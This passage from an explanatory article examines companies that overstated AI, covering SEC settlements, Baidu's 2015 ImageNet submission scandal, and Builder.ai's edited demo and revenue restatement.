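|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | March 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | Settled for $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | Settled for $175,000 |
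| Joonko, a recruitment start-up | June 2024 | Its customers, its revenue and its use of AI | SEC and prosecutors charged the founder |
| Presto, a restaurant technology company | January 2025 | Its system removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | Settled without a fine |

The companies that settled neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. Presto resembles Nate most closely. The Inquirer cites a 2023 Bloomberg report that Presto relied on outsourced workers for 70 percent of its orders. But Presto also had a working voice system, so a drive-through customer could not easily tell how much of the work was automated.

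In each of these cases, the company's own records could have exposed the false claim, and none of the companies trains leading AI models. The cases support Shultz's warning about small companies that say they use AI, but they provide little evidence about the abilities of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, which customers can test directly.

### Overselling technology that works

A company can also mislead people about a real ability by selecting its best results. In 2015 the Chinese technology company Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58 percent on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing objects in photographs, compared with Google's best of 4.82 percent. The organizers allowed two submissions a week to the server that held the hidden test answers, but found that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months. They barred the team for a year, and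 Baidu apologized. Thais cites the episode as a case of cheating to support exaggerated marketing.

Repeated attempts inflate a score because luck plays a part in each one. With 100,000 test images and an error rate near 4.8 percent, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points. The best of 200 equally good, independent attempts would beat its true rate by about 0.19 points, most of Baidu's 0.24-point lead. Versions of the same program make many of the same mistakes, so luck alone would add less. But a team can also use the scores to adjust its program to the hidden images. Baidu's software was good at recognizing objects, and the inflated score only made it look better than Google's.

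An April 2024 video from Builder.ai, a London company that built apps for business customers, is an example of an edited demonstration. It shows the company's system, Natasha, writing code for an app, then cuts away and returns when the code is ready. Former engineers confirmed that the system ran for a few minutes during the cut, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*. Natasha did write the code, so the cut misled viewers about its speed rather than its basic ability. A caption giving the real running time would have fixed this.

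When Builder.ai collapsed in May 2025, a story spread that 700 engineers in India had been posing as its AI. *The Pragmatic Engineer*, a software newsletter, repeated the claim, then corrected it after talking to people who had worked there. About 15 engineers had built a real code generator using OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. The company also used 500 to 1,000 outsourced developers in several countries to work on customers' apps. The story may have been easy to believe partly because *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in 2019 that the company, then called Engineer.ai, relied mostly on people for work it credited to AI.

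Builder.ai resembles Theranos more in its accounts than in its technology. It had raised more than $500 million from backers including Microsoft and SoftBank. After a financial review, it cut its sales figures from $180 million to about $45 million for 2023 and from $220 million to about $55 million for 2024, according to DealStreetAsia's *Potentially bogus sales, revised down revenues triggered Builder.ai collapse*. DealStreetAsia's *Builder.ai faked revenue with India's VerSe Innovation through round-tripping* describes an allegation that the company engaged in round-tripping with VerSe, an Indian business partner. In round-tripping, two companies bill each other for similar amounts, so both report revenue although little money changes hands overall. VerSe has denied the allegation.

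Builder.ai and its founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, denied misreporting sales. US prosecutors demanded the company's customer lists and accounting policies in 2025, but the status of their investigation is unclear, according to NeuronFeed. Coyle and Rubenfeld (2026) report in *Builder.ai's UK founder faces fraud claim in India* that Duggal also faced allegations in India in April 2026 that he had received millions of dollars in laundered funds.

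The original sales figures were about four times the corrected ones in both years, so growth from 2023 to 2024 was 22 percent either way. An investor who looked only at growth would have seen nothing wrong. DealStreetAsia reports that customers had not paid for some of the recorded sales for very long periods, so comparing the sales with the company's bank statements would have given investors reason to doubt the figures without testing its AI.
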